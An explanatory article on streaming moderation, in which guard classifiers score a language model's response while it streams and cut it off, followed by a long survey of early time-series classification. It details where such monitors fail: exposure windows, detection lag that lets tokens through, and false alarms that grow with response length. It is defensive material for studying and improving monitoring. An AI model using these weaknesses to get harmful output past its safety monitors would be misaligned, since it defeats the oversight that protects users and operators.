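# Stopping a harmful AI response while it is being generated: early classification and streaming moderation

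## What a moderator must decide while a response is still streaming

Streaming moderation means checking a language model's answer for harmful content while the model is still producing it, so that the answer can be cut off partway. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around one. Companies that offer these models usually also run a second program, called a guard, that scores the text for harm, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers designed most early guards to score finished text. In a chat window, however, the answer appears a word or so at a time, so the user has already read it by the time such a guard scores it. A guard that acts sooner has less evidence to go on. Researchers had already faced this trade-off in two older fields, the early classification of time series (labelling a sequence of measurements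 before all of it has arrived) and the detection of network attacks from the first data a connection carries.

### How the text appears and what a guard reads

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) writes this as generating token tᵢ from the prompt and the response so far, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁, which is called the prefix. A guard has no complete answer to inspect during streaming because the tokens after the prefix don't exist yet. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prefix can lead to different endings.

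Developers separately choose whether users see a response while it is being generated. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Streaming API responses*, the company's API by default generates the entire output before sending any of it. If developers turn streaming on, they can display the beginning while the model generates the rest. The page also warns that partial completions may be harder to evaluate, and moderation scores requested with the text arrive only after the full output is available.

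A guard is a classifier that takes the response, usually with the prompt as context, and returns a score, which a threshold turns into a verdict. Some guards are separate models, while others are small components attached to the generator that read its internal activations. A full-response guard is trained on completed responses and meant to score them. A streaming guard scores prefixes of the response, and if it does so at every token, a 500-token response yields 500 scores. Checking only the prompt is simpler but misses harm that begins well into an answer to an innocent question. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes a synthesis route after several paragraphs. The onset is the point where the content first becomes harmful.

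### Who pays for the wait

The fastest arrangement shows each token as soon as it is generated and runs the guard alongside. The guard then adds no delay, but if a response turns harmful, the reader is exposed to it, and so is anyone the reader might hurt with it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, documentation for a library of guards, notes that violating content may briefly appear before a guard triggers. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this period the exposure window. A service can withdraw the text afterwards, which helps a reader who did not want to see it, but a reader who wanted harmful instructions may already have copied them.

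Holding the whole response until the guard has finished prevents users from seeing unchecked text, and the same OpenAI library does this by default. But every user has to wait, including the great majority whose answers are harmless. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate, and the user sees nothing until it has been generated and checked.

A middle option between the two is a buffer, a stretch of generated text that the service holds back until the guard has checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default mode of Amazon's cloud service. At the same speed, a buffer of 20 tokens delays the text by 0.4 seconds, after which it appears at its normal pace. The guard still has to judge an incomplete answer, and if a later stretch turns out to be harmful, the text released earlier is already on the screen.

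Stopping a response also burdens the user and the developer whose product broke off in mid-sentence. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes on the company's API, the stream ends with a code that marks a refusal. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation, because continuing without a reset brings further refusals. Sending the same request to the same model usually fails again, so Anthropic recommends retrying on a different model. The API returns the refusal as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not notice how often refusals happen. This outcome is fair when the request is harmful, but a user whose harmless request is stopped goes through the same procedure.

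### Stop or continue

After each token, a trigger rule determines from the scores so far whether to stop the response or let it continue. The simplest rule stops at the first score above a threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) frames the decision in terms of classical statistics, defining the alarm time as the first moment when a statistic computed from everything observed so far exceeds a limit set to control false alarms.

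A decision to stop is final. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report on one such system, states that "we cannot retract the decision to stop streaming". Continuing commits the service to only one more token, and the moderator can still stop the response later. A response counts as safe only if it ends without an alarm. Under the simplest rule, the highest score in the response therefore determines the outcome, so one high score stops a safe response even if the other 499 scores are low.

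The choice is hard because many prefixes are ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could open a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. A guard that stops the response there will interrupt some chemistry lessons, but one that waits for the procedure to become explicit may let part of it through.

A streaming guard can make four kinds of error. Like a guard that checks finished text, it can miss a harmful response or stop a safe one. Streaming adds the late stop, which comes after the user has already read harmful text, and the premature stop, which comes before anything in the prefix justifies it.

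A premature stop based on the topic alone is an error even if the response was going to turn harmful. The guard would also have stopped the same opening if it had led somewhere harmless, so its correct verdict was partly luck. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough. Kavumba and colleagues train their guard to predict likely continuations, and they think "To build a bomb, first you must" deserves a high score although it contains no instruction yet. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found that published evaluations differ in how they score an alarm before the onset of harm. Some give it the same credit as an alarm in the first harmful sentence, some give it none, and one counts it as a miss. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues consider the early alarm the valuable one, because only an alarm before the onset leaves time to prevent all of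 the harm.

### Measuring a guard on ten responses

Suppose a guard monitors ten responses of 200 tokens each, four harmful and six safe.

| Response | Harm begins at token | Guard stops at token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | caught, 10 tokens after the onset |
| B | 100 | 160 | caught, 60 tokens after the onset |
| C | 120 | 30 | caught, 90 tokens before the onset |
| D | 150 | never | missed |
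| E | never | 80 | false alarm |
| F | never | 120 | false alarm |
| G, H, I, J | never | never | correctly left alone |

The false alarm rate is the share of safe responses that the guard stops at any point, here two of six, or 33%. Recall is the share of harmful responses that it catches, three of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, three of five, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%.

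Papers on guards most often report F1, which varies with how common harm is in the test set because precision does. A guard with 75% recall and a 1% false alarm rate has an F1 of 85% on a test set that is half harmful. In traffic where one response in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 responses contain ten harmful ones. The same guard catches seven or eight of them and also stops about 100 safe responses, so its F1 falls to 13%. One test that Kavumba and colleagues use contains only harmful responses, so no alarm can be false and F1 depends only on recall.

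Detection delay measures when the alarm came, which none of these figures do. It is how much of the response has passed at a correct alarm, as a token count or a fraction. For A, B and C it is 50, 160 and 30 tokens, an average of 80 tokens or 40% of the response. A low average can be misleading because premature stops reduce it, and here response C, the premature stop, lowers it the most. De Negri and colleagues object that a delay counted from the start of the response doesn't show whether the harm had already begun. They instead subtract the onset, which gives +10, +60 and −90 here, and take the median, +10. (The mean, about −7, would suggest that the guard typically fired before the harm, when it fired after in two cases of three.) Counting from the onset is better where the onsets have been marked, but marking them is laborious, and many datasets have only one label per response.

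### Five hundred chances to be wrong

A streaming guard has to be right about a safe response at every check, because one false alarm stops the response. Suppose it checks after every token, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A safe response of 500 tokens then has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of passing every check, so the guard stops about 39% of such responses. It would stop about 10% of safe responses with 100 tokens and 86% of those with 2,000. To stop only 1% of safe 500-token responses, each check could have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a false alarm.

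In their study of models that fall into repetitive loops, De Negri and colleagues use a monitor that flags tokens at random as a baseline for chance. Flagging only about one token in 10,000 is enough for this monitor to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy responses.

Real scores are correlated. Each prefix is the previous one with one token added, so consecutive scores are usually close and false flags come in runs. If these runs were blocks of 25 tokens, with each block flagged entirely or not at all, a 500-token response would have 20 independent chances of a false flag instead of 500. The guard would then stop about 2% of safe responses instead of 39%, with the same 0.1% of tokens flagged. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in text, describes two extremes for repeated tests. Extra tests don't raise the overall false alarm rate if all the tests' false alarms coincide, but they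 raise it by the full amount if the false alarms are independent. Correlation doesn't guarantee a low rate, however. In *ByteMark*'s search over six candidate tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), the measured rate was close to the one for independent tests.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, rebuilt Kelp, a detector that reads the generator's internal activations, and ran it on responses from three models. On the WildGuard safety dataset, Kelp flagged 2.6%, 3.0% and 3.7% of safe responses when it scored them after they were finished, and 7.5%, 8.4% and 6.7% when an alarm at any token counted. Repeated checking therefore roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms. This increase is serious, but it is far smaller than it would be if false alarms were independent from token to token. In that case, a 2.6% chance at each token would stop 93% of safe responses 100 tokens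 long. *TRACE* also proposes its own detector, which shows almost no increase, but its finished-response and streaming scores come from two different outputs of the same network, so comparing the two rates does not isolate the effect of checking more often.

Correlation also concentrates the false alarms on certain responses. A soup recipe may never come close to triggering an alarm, while the answer to a nurse's question about overdose thresholds, an example from Lenin and colleagues, may score high throughout. As a result, fewer people get false alarms, but those who do get them repeatedly.

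Length itself increases the risk of a false alarm. On a second dataset, both detectors that Garg and colleagues compared made most of their false alarms on the longest fifth of the responses. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the same bias in whole conversations, where a classifier is more likely to flag at least one message by mistake as the conversation gets longer.

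A standard remedy for repeated testing is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) points out that this does not directly apply when the number of tests is not fixed. Moderating a stream has this problem because nobody knows in advance how long a response will be. The workable approach is to count false alarms per response and set the threshold using the highest score each safe response reaches. Statistical methods such as *E-valuator* (2025) can turn this into a bound on the false alarm rate.

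### The tokens that slip through

Even a correct alarm takes time to compute and to reach the software that displays the text. At 50 tokens a second, a guard that lags by 200 milliseconds lets ten more tokens through (50 × 0.2), or about seven or eight English words. At 100 tokens a second, it lets 20 through. Ten tokens may contain an entire threat or slur, but that much of a long synthesis route is probably not much use to anyone.

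This assumes a constant lag, which requires the guard to keep pace with the generator. Kavumba and colleagues measured decision times of 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds for the guards they tested, or 24% to 97% of the time Llama3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, needs to generate one token. The slowest guard therefore only just keeps up with that model.

Lenin and colleagues let their guard score one token while the generator produces the next, so it adds delay only if its step takes longer than the generator's. With 64 streams sharing one processor, they report a time of 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream. But that figure is a 23.7-millisecond step divided by 64, and each stream still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its score. A generator running at 50 tokens a second takes only 20 milliseconds per token, so a guard that scored tokens one at a time would be almost 80 tokens behind by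 the end of a 500-token response. Scoring two waiting tokens in one pass would clear the backlog. Lenin and colleagues also expect that an optimisation they did not apply would make the step for a single stream much faster.

A buffer can compensate for a constant lag. If the service holds back ten tokens, a verdict that comes 200 milliseconds late still arrives before the token it concerns reaches the screen. The user waits an extra 200 milliseconds instead of seeing ten tokens of harmful text. A buffer helps much less when the guard detects harm late. In response B above, the alarm came 60 tokens after the harmful text began. With the lag, the user would see about 70 tokens of harmful text, and the ten-token buffer would reduce that to 60.

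## Early classification of time series: rules for when to stop waiting

A guard's trigger rule partly determines how late it stops a harmful response. Researchers were comparing trigger rules long before chatbots streamed text, in a field called early classification of time series. The field deals with questions such as whether a heartbeat trace is normal or which household appliance is drawing power. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark, traces the first explicit mention of the problem to 2004.

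### A classifier and a trigger rule

A complete series has T measurements, x₁ to x_T, and belongs to an unknown class y. At time t the system has only the prefix, x₁ to x_t. It can wait for the next measurement or announce a class ŷ, and an announcement is final. At time T it has to announce something. (Classical sequential hypothesis tests solve a version of this problem in which the measurements are independent, but neighbouring measurements in a time series usually aren't.)

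Most published systems have two components. A classifier uses the prefix to estimate a probability for each class, and a trigger rule uses the classifier's outputs to determine whether to wait or stop. On stopping, the system outputs the most probable class. Renault and colleagues call such systems separable because a developer can replace the trigger rule and keep the classifier.

Developers train both components on complete, labelled series. They can cut each series at many points and check what the classifier would have predicted at each one. They commonly cut at every 5% of the length and train twenty classifiers, one per length, although some systems use a single classifier that accepts prefixes of any length.

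A streaming guard has a narrower choice, since it can only announce harm, whereas a time-series system can commit early to any class.

### Putting a price on waiting

To compare trigger rules, one needs a common unit for errors and delays. The usual formula adds two costs:

cost = C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t)

C_m is the misclassification cost of answering ŷ when the true class is y. C_d is the delay cost of answering at time t, and it normally rises with t. A rule's score is its average cost over all the test series.

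Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and delay adds a penalty of c times the fraction of the series seen. A classifier is right 70% of the time after 20% of the series, 85% after 40%, 92% after 60% and 95% at the end.

| Share of the series seen | Accuracy | Average error cost | Total cost if c = 0.2 | Total cost if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
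| 40% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.23 | **0.35** |
| 60% | 92% | 0.08 | **0.20** | 0.38 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best stopping point is 60% when c is 0.2 and 40% when c is 0.5. Waiting from 40% to 60% prevents seven errors per hundred series but adds a delay penalty of 0.2c to each series, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.35. By the same calculation, waiting from 20% to 40% is worthwhile only if c is below 0.75, and waiting from 60% to the end only if c is below 0.075.

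These are the best stopping points if every series has to stop at the same time. A rule that adapts to each series could do much better. Suppose that once the classifier gets a series right, it stays right. An ideal rule would then stop 70 of every 100 series at 20%, another 15 at 40%, 7 at 60% and 3 at the end. It would also stop the 5 that the classifier never gets right at 20%. With c at 0.2, the average cost would be about 0.11 instead of 0.20. No real rule can achieve this, because it would have to know when the classifier is right, but the gap shows how much better stopping times could reduce the cost.

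### Fixed times and confidence thresholds

The simplest rule stops every series at the same fraction of its length. This works well if the informative part comes at about the same place in each series. But *TEASER* (Schäfer, 2019) describes hour-long recordings of microwave ovens in which the burst of power that identifies an oven came anywhere from 5% to 50% of the way through. A fixed stopping time would have to be about half an hour to be safe for all of them, although three minutes would have been enough for the earliest.

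A confidence threshold adapts to each series by stopping as soon as the highest class probability exceeds a limit, such as 90%. Developers usually try many limits on the training data and keep the one with the lowest average penalty for errors and delay. For a single limit to make sense at every length, the probabilities must be calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time whether the classifier has a tenth of the series or all of it.

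Mori, Mendiburu and colleagues (2017), in *Early classification of time series by simultaneously optimizing the accuracy and earliness*, extended this idea with a method known as the Stopping Rule. It stops when

γ₁p₁ + γ₂p₂ + γ₃(t/T) > 0,

where p₁ is the highest class probability, p₂ is its lead over the second highest, and t/T is the fraction of the series seen. The training procedure chooses the three weights. The lead matters because a top probability of 50% is much more convincing when the runner-up has 10% than when it has 45%. The time term lets the rule become less demanding, or more so, as the series goes on.

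### A safe time for each class

Some classes are recognisable earlier than others. ECDIRE, another method that Mori and colleagues published in 2017, therefore learns a separate safe time for each class. It finds these times by training classifiers at successive fractions of the series and recording when predictions of each class become accurate enough to trust. It also learns how far the top class must lead the runner-up. For a new series, ECDIRE accepts a prediction only if the safe time for that class has passed and the lead is large enough.

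Hossain and Gani (2026), in *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, measured how far apart such times can be. They used satellite records of 1,000 meltwater lakes on the Greenland Ice Sheet, each of which drained rapidly, drained slowly, refroze or was buried by snow. They cut the records off at 14 dates, trained a separate classifier for each date, and noted when the F1 for each outcome first reached 80%. Rapid drainage reached it by July 15 and slow drainage by August 1, but burial took until September 1 and refreezing until September 15. Hossain and Gani had expected a difference of this kind because drainage is an event, while the other two outcomes depend partly on drainage not happening, which is harder to establish early.

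### A second classifier and repeated agreement

TEASER replaces the fixed confidence limit with a second classifier that learns when to trust the first. In the standard configuration, it works through these steps each time another 5% of the series arrives:

1. The first classifier computes a probability for each class.
2. The second classifier receives the favoured class, all the probabilities and the lead over the runner-up, and accepts or rejects the prediction.
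3. TEASER announces the class if it has accepted the same answer v times in a row. Otherwise it waits.

Once the prefixes are long enough, the first classifier often makes no errors on its own training data, which leaves the second classifier no examples of untrustworthy predictions to learn from. TEASER therefore uses a one-class model as the second classifier. It learns a boundary around correct predictions only and rejects anything outside it. Training then tries values of v from one to five. If no answer has qualified by the end of the series, TEASER gives the first classifier's final prediction without any check, according to *Early Time-Series Classification Algorithms* (2022).

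Schäfer compared TEASER with four older methods on 45 public datasets. On average it reached 75% accuracy after 23% of the series, while ECDIRE reached 72.6% after 50%. The most accurate competitor reached 74% but needed 71% of the series. TEASER's choice of v maximises the harmonic mean of accuracy and the fraction of the series left unseen:

HM = 2 × accuracy × (1 − earliness) / (accuracy + 1 − earliness),

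where earliness is the average fraction seen, so a lower value is better. TEASER had the best harmonic mean on 36 of the 45 datasets, though the competitors' designers had aimed for accuracy rather than for this measure. The harmonic mean also fixes the exchange rate between errors and delay. A user for whom errors are much more expensive than waiting has no way to express that.

Checking more often made TEASER decide earlier and less accurately. Predictions from nearly identical snapshots are correlated, like a guard's scores at neighbouring tokens, so several agreeing predictions in a row are weak evidence. Schäfer suggests compensating with a larger v.

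### Estimating whether waiting will pay

Low confidence alone is a poor reason to wait, because more data may not help. Dachraoui and colleagues proposed in 2015 to compare the expected cost of stopping now with the expected cost of stopping at each later time. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, developed this into a family of methods called ECONOMY. The methods first divide the training series into groups g. For a prefix x_t, the expected cost of waiting τ more steps is then

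f_τ(x_t) = Σ_g P(g | x_t) Σ_y P(y | g) Σ_ŷ P_{t+τ}(ŷ | y, g) C_m(ŷ | y) + C_d(t + τ).

The first factor is the probability that the series belongs to group g. The second is the frequency of class y in that group. The third is the probability that the classifier will predict ŷ at time t + τ when the true class is y, estimated from its past errors on that group. ECONOMY computes this cost for every remaining time and stops if the lowest value is at τ = 0. Otherwise it takes the next measurement and repeats the calculation.

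In the earlier example, with c at 0.5 and a series that is 40% complete, waiting until 60% adds 0.10 to the delay cost. If the classifier's accuracy on similar series is 60% now and will be 80% by then, waiting reduces the error cost by 0.20 and is worthwhile. If its accuracy will stay at 60% to the end, ECONOMY stops immediately, at a cost of 0.60 (0.40 for errors and 0.20 for delay). A rule that requires 90% confidence would probably wait until the end of the series, at a cost of 0.90 (0.40 for errors and 0.50 for delay).

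The quality of the estimate depends on how the series are grouped. Dachraoui and colleagues grouped them by shape. The ECONOMY-γ version groups them by the classifier's level of confidence and uses a Markov chain (a table of the probabilities of moving from one level to another) to predict how confidence will change. Achenchabe and colleagues found that grouping by confidence worked better. Another method, CALIMERA, uses no groups and trains a regression model to predict directly how the cost of stopping now compares with the lowest cost of stopping later.

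### Learning both parts together

All these methods train the classifier first and then add a trigger rule. Rußwurm, Lefèvre and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end Learning for Early Classification of Time Series*, trained the two together, in a method later named ELECTS. A neural network reads the series and produces two outputs at each step, the class probabilities and a probability δ_t of stopping now. The chance that the system reaches step t and stops there is

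P(t) = δ_t × (1 − δ_{t−1}) × … × (1 − δ₁).

If δ is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 at three successive steps, the system stops at them with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The value at the final step is always 1, which forces an answer. The training loss is the expected cost over all possible stopping times:

loss = Σ_t P(t) × [α(1 − p_t) + (1 − α)t/T],

where p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and α sets the weight of errors against delay. Because P(t) multiplies the cost at each step, ordinary gradient descent can adjust the stopping probabilities along with the rest of the network. Training can shift P(t) towards moments when the network already recognises the class, and can change the network so that it recognises the class sooner.

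Rußwurm and colleagues tested the method on 46 datasets. With α at 0.8, its combined score was better than the Stopping Rule's on only 5 datasets and worse on 40. Its accuracy was similar, but it decided later. Its practical advantages are that one network handles prefixes of every length and that developers can add the stopping output to a network they have already trained.

### The 2024 benchmark

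Earlier comparisons often changed the classifier and the trigger rule at the same time. TEASER's good results, for instance, came with a different classifier from ECDIRE's. In their benchmark, Renault and colleagues gave every trigger rule the same calibrated classifier, MiniROCKET, which is fast and among the most accurate for time series. They tested seven published methods, including TEASER in two versions, and three baselines: answering as soon as possible, waiting for the whole series, and the plain confidence threshold. They left out methods that learn the classifier and the trigger rule together, such as ELECTS.

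The main test covered 77 datasets from the field's usual archive, with the same penalty for every error and a delay penalty that rose linearly. Renault and colleagues weighted errors by α and delay by 1 − α, and repeated the test for values of α from 0 to 1. The c in the earlier example equals (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.8 corresponds to c = 0.25.

ECONOMY, CALIMERA, the Stopping Rule and the plain confidence threshold were clearly ahead for almost every weight. The threshold was so obvious that, as far as Renault and colleagues knew, nobody had published it as a method. The two baselines that don't use the data outperformed most of the published methods across seven of the ten weights, and answering immediately was as good as the best rules when delay was heavily penalized. ECDIRE does not adjust to the weight, so it always stopped after about half of the series, with an accuracy of about 77%.

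A second test imitated the detection of rare faults. The rare class made up 20% of the examples, missing it cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the delay cost grew exponentially. ECONOMY was best overall, though the Stopping Rule matched or passed it when delay had little weight. The confidence threshold fell out of the top group but still did surprisingly well. Renault and colleagues attribute this to the delay cost rising steeply only after about 60% of the series, by which time the threshold rule has usually stopped. ECONOMY led on a new collection of 34 datasets, but on the older archive, with the same kind of costs, CALIMERA was ahead at every weight.

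Renault and colleagues assembled the new collection because about 71% of the field's reference datasets are z-normalised, which means that each complete series has been shifted and rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A live system cannot do this, because the calculation needs measurements that haven't arrived. Normalisation can also leak information about the future, because a normalised series that is nearly flat at the start has to vary more later.

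Renault and colleagues tested whether rules had benefited from such leaks by comparing results on the new datasets with results on normalised copies. Most rules did slightly worse on the normalised copies, but the differences were significant only at α = 0.8, for the Stopping Rule and one version of TEASER. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. With linear costs, the ranking on the unnormalised data was also much the same as on the archive. These results are reassuring about the ranking, but they don't prove that the archive is free of leaks, since the variance in these particular datasets may be unrelated to the class. Critics of the field also question more broadly whether its datasets resemble real streams.

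Calibration made a clearer difference. Without it, CALIMERA and the confidence threshold both became significantly worse.

### Newer comparisons

*Alert* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same group, tested a trigger rule that learns by reinforcement. The rule tries waiting and stopping on the training series and adjusts to the resulting costs. *Alert* compared it with the leading rules on 30 datasets. With exponential delay costs and unequal error costs, the learned rule had the best average rank for most weights. With linear delay costs and equal error costs, the rules did not differ significantly. The learned rule's performance also depended heavily on its inputs. When it received only the confidence level that ECONOMY uses, ECONOMY beat it on almost 85% of the datasets at α = 0.8. The successful version combined the class probabilities, the top class's lead over the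 runner-up, the time and other features from earlier methods.

A fixed stopping time can be competitive when labelled data is scarce. *FETERS* (2026) describes a method that chooses one stopping fraction for a whole dataset. The method had the highest average harmonic mean in the paper's comparison, and its average stopping point changed by only 0.016 when the training data shrank from the full set to a handful of examples.

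Costs can also change after training. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, simulated this on synthetic data and let the trigger rules keep learning during use. A confidence threshold that averaged over all past costs failed to adapt, while a version that gave older costs progressively less weight did much better. Some rules, including these thresholds and an updated CALIMERA, can keep learning only if they get data from after the point where they stopped. The reinforcement-learning rule adapted well without that data. This matters when stopping prevents the rest of the series from being observed, as when a service cuts off a response before it is fully generated.

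Joint training looks more attractive than it did in 2019 if the data changes over time. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (Renault and Cornuéjols, 2026) gives the example of toxic content on social media, because what counts as toxic can shift with events such as elections. Its tests all used variations on a single artificial dataset. When the informative pattern moved gradually from the start of the series to the end, the jointly trained ELECTS accumulated a cost of 17.3, against 31.9 for a separable system that updated both of its parts. When the pattern jumped suddenly, ELECTS did not learn to wait long enough and accumulated 30.0, against 23.3 for the separable system. DQeND, a new jointly trained method, did best in both scenarios, with 16.2 and 18.9, but ELECTS beat it when the classes themselves changed.

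### Detecting risk from a user's posts

The eRisk shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, apply early classification to text. The first, in 2017, asked teams to identify Reddit users with depression from their successive posts. According to *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022), the data covered 137 depressed users and 755 others. The organisers found the depressed users through statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and removed the posts containing them. The label therefore applies to the user, and no particular post marks the onset of depression.

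The organisers divided each user's history into ten chunks and released one chunk a week, starting with the oldest. After each chunk, a system could classify the user or wait for more. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) notes that teams could not reverse a submitted prediction. The 2018 edition used the same procedure for depression and added a task on anorexia, as *t-SS3* (2019) describes.

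Besides F1, the organisers used a measure that penalises delay, the early risk detection error, or ERDE. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) gives the cost for one user, after the system has seen k posts, as follows:

| Decision | User at risk | User not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | lc_o(k) × c_tp | c_fp |
| No alarm | c_fn | 0 |

The delay factor is

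lc_o(k) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − o)),

where o works as a soft deadline. In 2017 the organisers set c_fn and c_tp to 1 and c_fp to about 0.13, the share of depressed users in the test set. The score is the average cost over all users, and lower is better. With o set to 5, a correct alarm costs 0.12 after three posts, 0.50 after five, 0.88 after seven and 0.99 after ten. A late alarm is therefore almost as bad as none, a choice that *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) justifies by the serious consequences of late detection. For users who are not at risk, the timing makes no difference.

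These values can reward odd behaviour. With o at 5, an alarm after ten posts reduces the penalty by less than 0.01 if it is right and adds 0.13 if it is wrong, so a system scores better by staying silent unless it is more than 95% sure. With o at 50, the measure tolerates many false alarms. If posts arrived one at a time, a system that flagged every user after the first post would score about 11.3%, better than the 13.0% for never raising an alarm.

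The weekly chunks made the deadline of five posts even harder to meet. A user who wrote 60 posts in the first chunk had reached k = 60 before any system could respond. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata* scores a hypothetical system that flags only the 18 depressed users with fewer than ten messages per chunk and misses the other 34. Its recall is 35%, and its ERDE with o at 5 is 10.61%. Correctly flagging the other 34 would raise recall to 100% but improve the ERDE by less than 0.06 percentage points, because those alarms would all come after the deadline.

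## The dispute over whether early classification works on real streams

The datasets used to compare these trigger rules consist mostly of short recordings cut from longer ones. Each recording has a known start and belongs to one of the dataset's classes. A sensor in use produces a continuous stream, in which the event of interest may be rare and its start is unmarked. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) argued in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* that this difference undermines the field. They doubted that any of its dozens of published methods could work in practice. They thought researchers should stop publishing on early classification unless somebody could produce a real, public dataset on which it is useful. Keogh had contributed to the field himself, as a co-author of ECDIRE and the creator of GunPoint, one of its most popular datasets.

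### Cat, cattle and flour

Wu and colleagues illustrate their objection with a classifier for spoken words. Suppose it has learned to tell recordings of "cat" from "dog", and can identify the word before the speaker finishes it. On the sentence "It was said that Cathy's dogmatic catechism dogmatized catholic doggery", it would raise six false alarms, three for each word.

The prefix problem, as Wu and colleagues call it, is that the pattern of interest may also be the beginning of a longer, harmless one. "Cattle" and "catalog" both begin with "cat", so even a classifier that waits for all three letters can't be sure the word is "cat". They count 88 English words that begin with "gun" and 26 that begin with "point".

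The inclusion problem arises when a pattern contains smaller parts that are common on their own. A classifier for "lightweight" and "paperweight" can do very well after the first 10% to 20% of a recording, since the words differ at the start and share the last 54% of the signal. But "light" and "paper" are everyday words, so the classifier will repeatedly raise false alarms on phrases like "morning light" and "paper cut", which come up far more often than paperweights.

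In the homophone problem, two unrelated events produce nearly the same signal. A verse of Leviticus containing "whither" and "flour" would trigger a classifier meant to detect the spoken words "wither" and "flower". To show that this happens outside speech, Wu and colleagues took two GunPoint recordings, each tracking an actor's right hand over 150 measurements. They searched for similar stretches in an hour of eye movements, eight hours of insect behaviour and a smoothed random walk (a running total of random steps) almost 17 million points long. In all three, they found stretches that resembled one of the gestures much more closely than the two gestures resembled each other. A long enough search will usually find a close match for a smooth curve, and a monitor that runs all day performs such a search.

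### Why withdrawing an alarm does not help

Wu and colleagues argue against letting a classifier report "cat" and then withdraw the report when the rest of "cattle" arrives. They say an early answer is valuable only if somebody acts on it immediately, and by the time the classifier withdraws the alarm, the operator has already acted. An operator who waits to see whether the alarm will stand gains nothing from getting it early. Even if the only action is to sound an alarm, people who hear too many false alarms stop responding.

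How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the costs. In an example from Wu and colleagues, foam in a distillation column costs $1,000 to clean up, and an engineer can prevent it by adjusting a valve, which costs $200. Five interventions cost as much as one incident, so at least one alarm in five must be right to break even. (Wu and colleagues put the limit at five false alarms for each true one, but that makes six interventions, which would cost $1,200.) When they inserted GunPoint recordings into long random walks and ran TEASER on them, they got thousands of false alarms for each true one. This shows how badly a classifier can do when its training data contained only two gestures, but the ratio depends on how much random walk surrounds each gesture, so it doesn't predict the performance of any real sensor.

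They also question whether the time gained is useful. One paper gave heart disease as a motivation for its method, which classified heartbeats after 64% of each beat. A beat in its data lasts about half a second, so the warning would reach a doctor 0.18 seconds sooner, with a 17% chance of being false.

The best case for early classification that Wu and colleagues could find was detecting dustbathing in chickens. They had more than 12.5 billion measurements from sensors on the birds' backs, and a shortened template detected the behaviour about as accurately as the full one. A farmer could flash a light to interrupt it, and a mistaken flash would do little harm. However, finding the shorter template took a few minutes of looking at the data and no special algorithm.

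The critique applies only to predictions from the shape of an unfinished pattern. Wu and colleagues do not object to an alarm that sounds when the pressure in a boiler nears its limit, because that alarm depends on the pressure itself.

### GunPoint and the view into the future

Wu and colleagues also argued that many of the published accuracies depended on information a live system would not have. The cause is z-normalisation, which relies on the mean and standard deviation of the complete series. A small example shows how this reveals the future:

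| Raw series | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, −2 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

The two series have the same first three raw measurements, so no method could tell them apart before the fourth. In the normalised versions, a method could tell from the first value whether a rise or a fall is coming.

A live system can't normalise this way, so it will meet data on a different scale from its training data. Wu and colleagues imitated this by adding a random number between −1 and 1 to each GunPoint test series, which moved the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They compare the shift to tilting the camera by about 1.9 degrees or replacing an actor with a slightly taller one. All six algorithms they tested became much less accurate:

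| Algorithm | Original test series | Shifted test series | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSC-KDE | 95.3% | 58.7% | 36.6 points |
| EDSC-CHE | 94.7% | 62.7% | 32 points |
| Reliable classification, LDG version | 91.3% | 71.3% | 20 points |
| Reliable classification | 90.0% | 70.0% | 20 points |
| ECTS and RelaxedECTS (same result) | 86.7% | 68.7% | 18 points |

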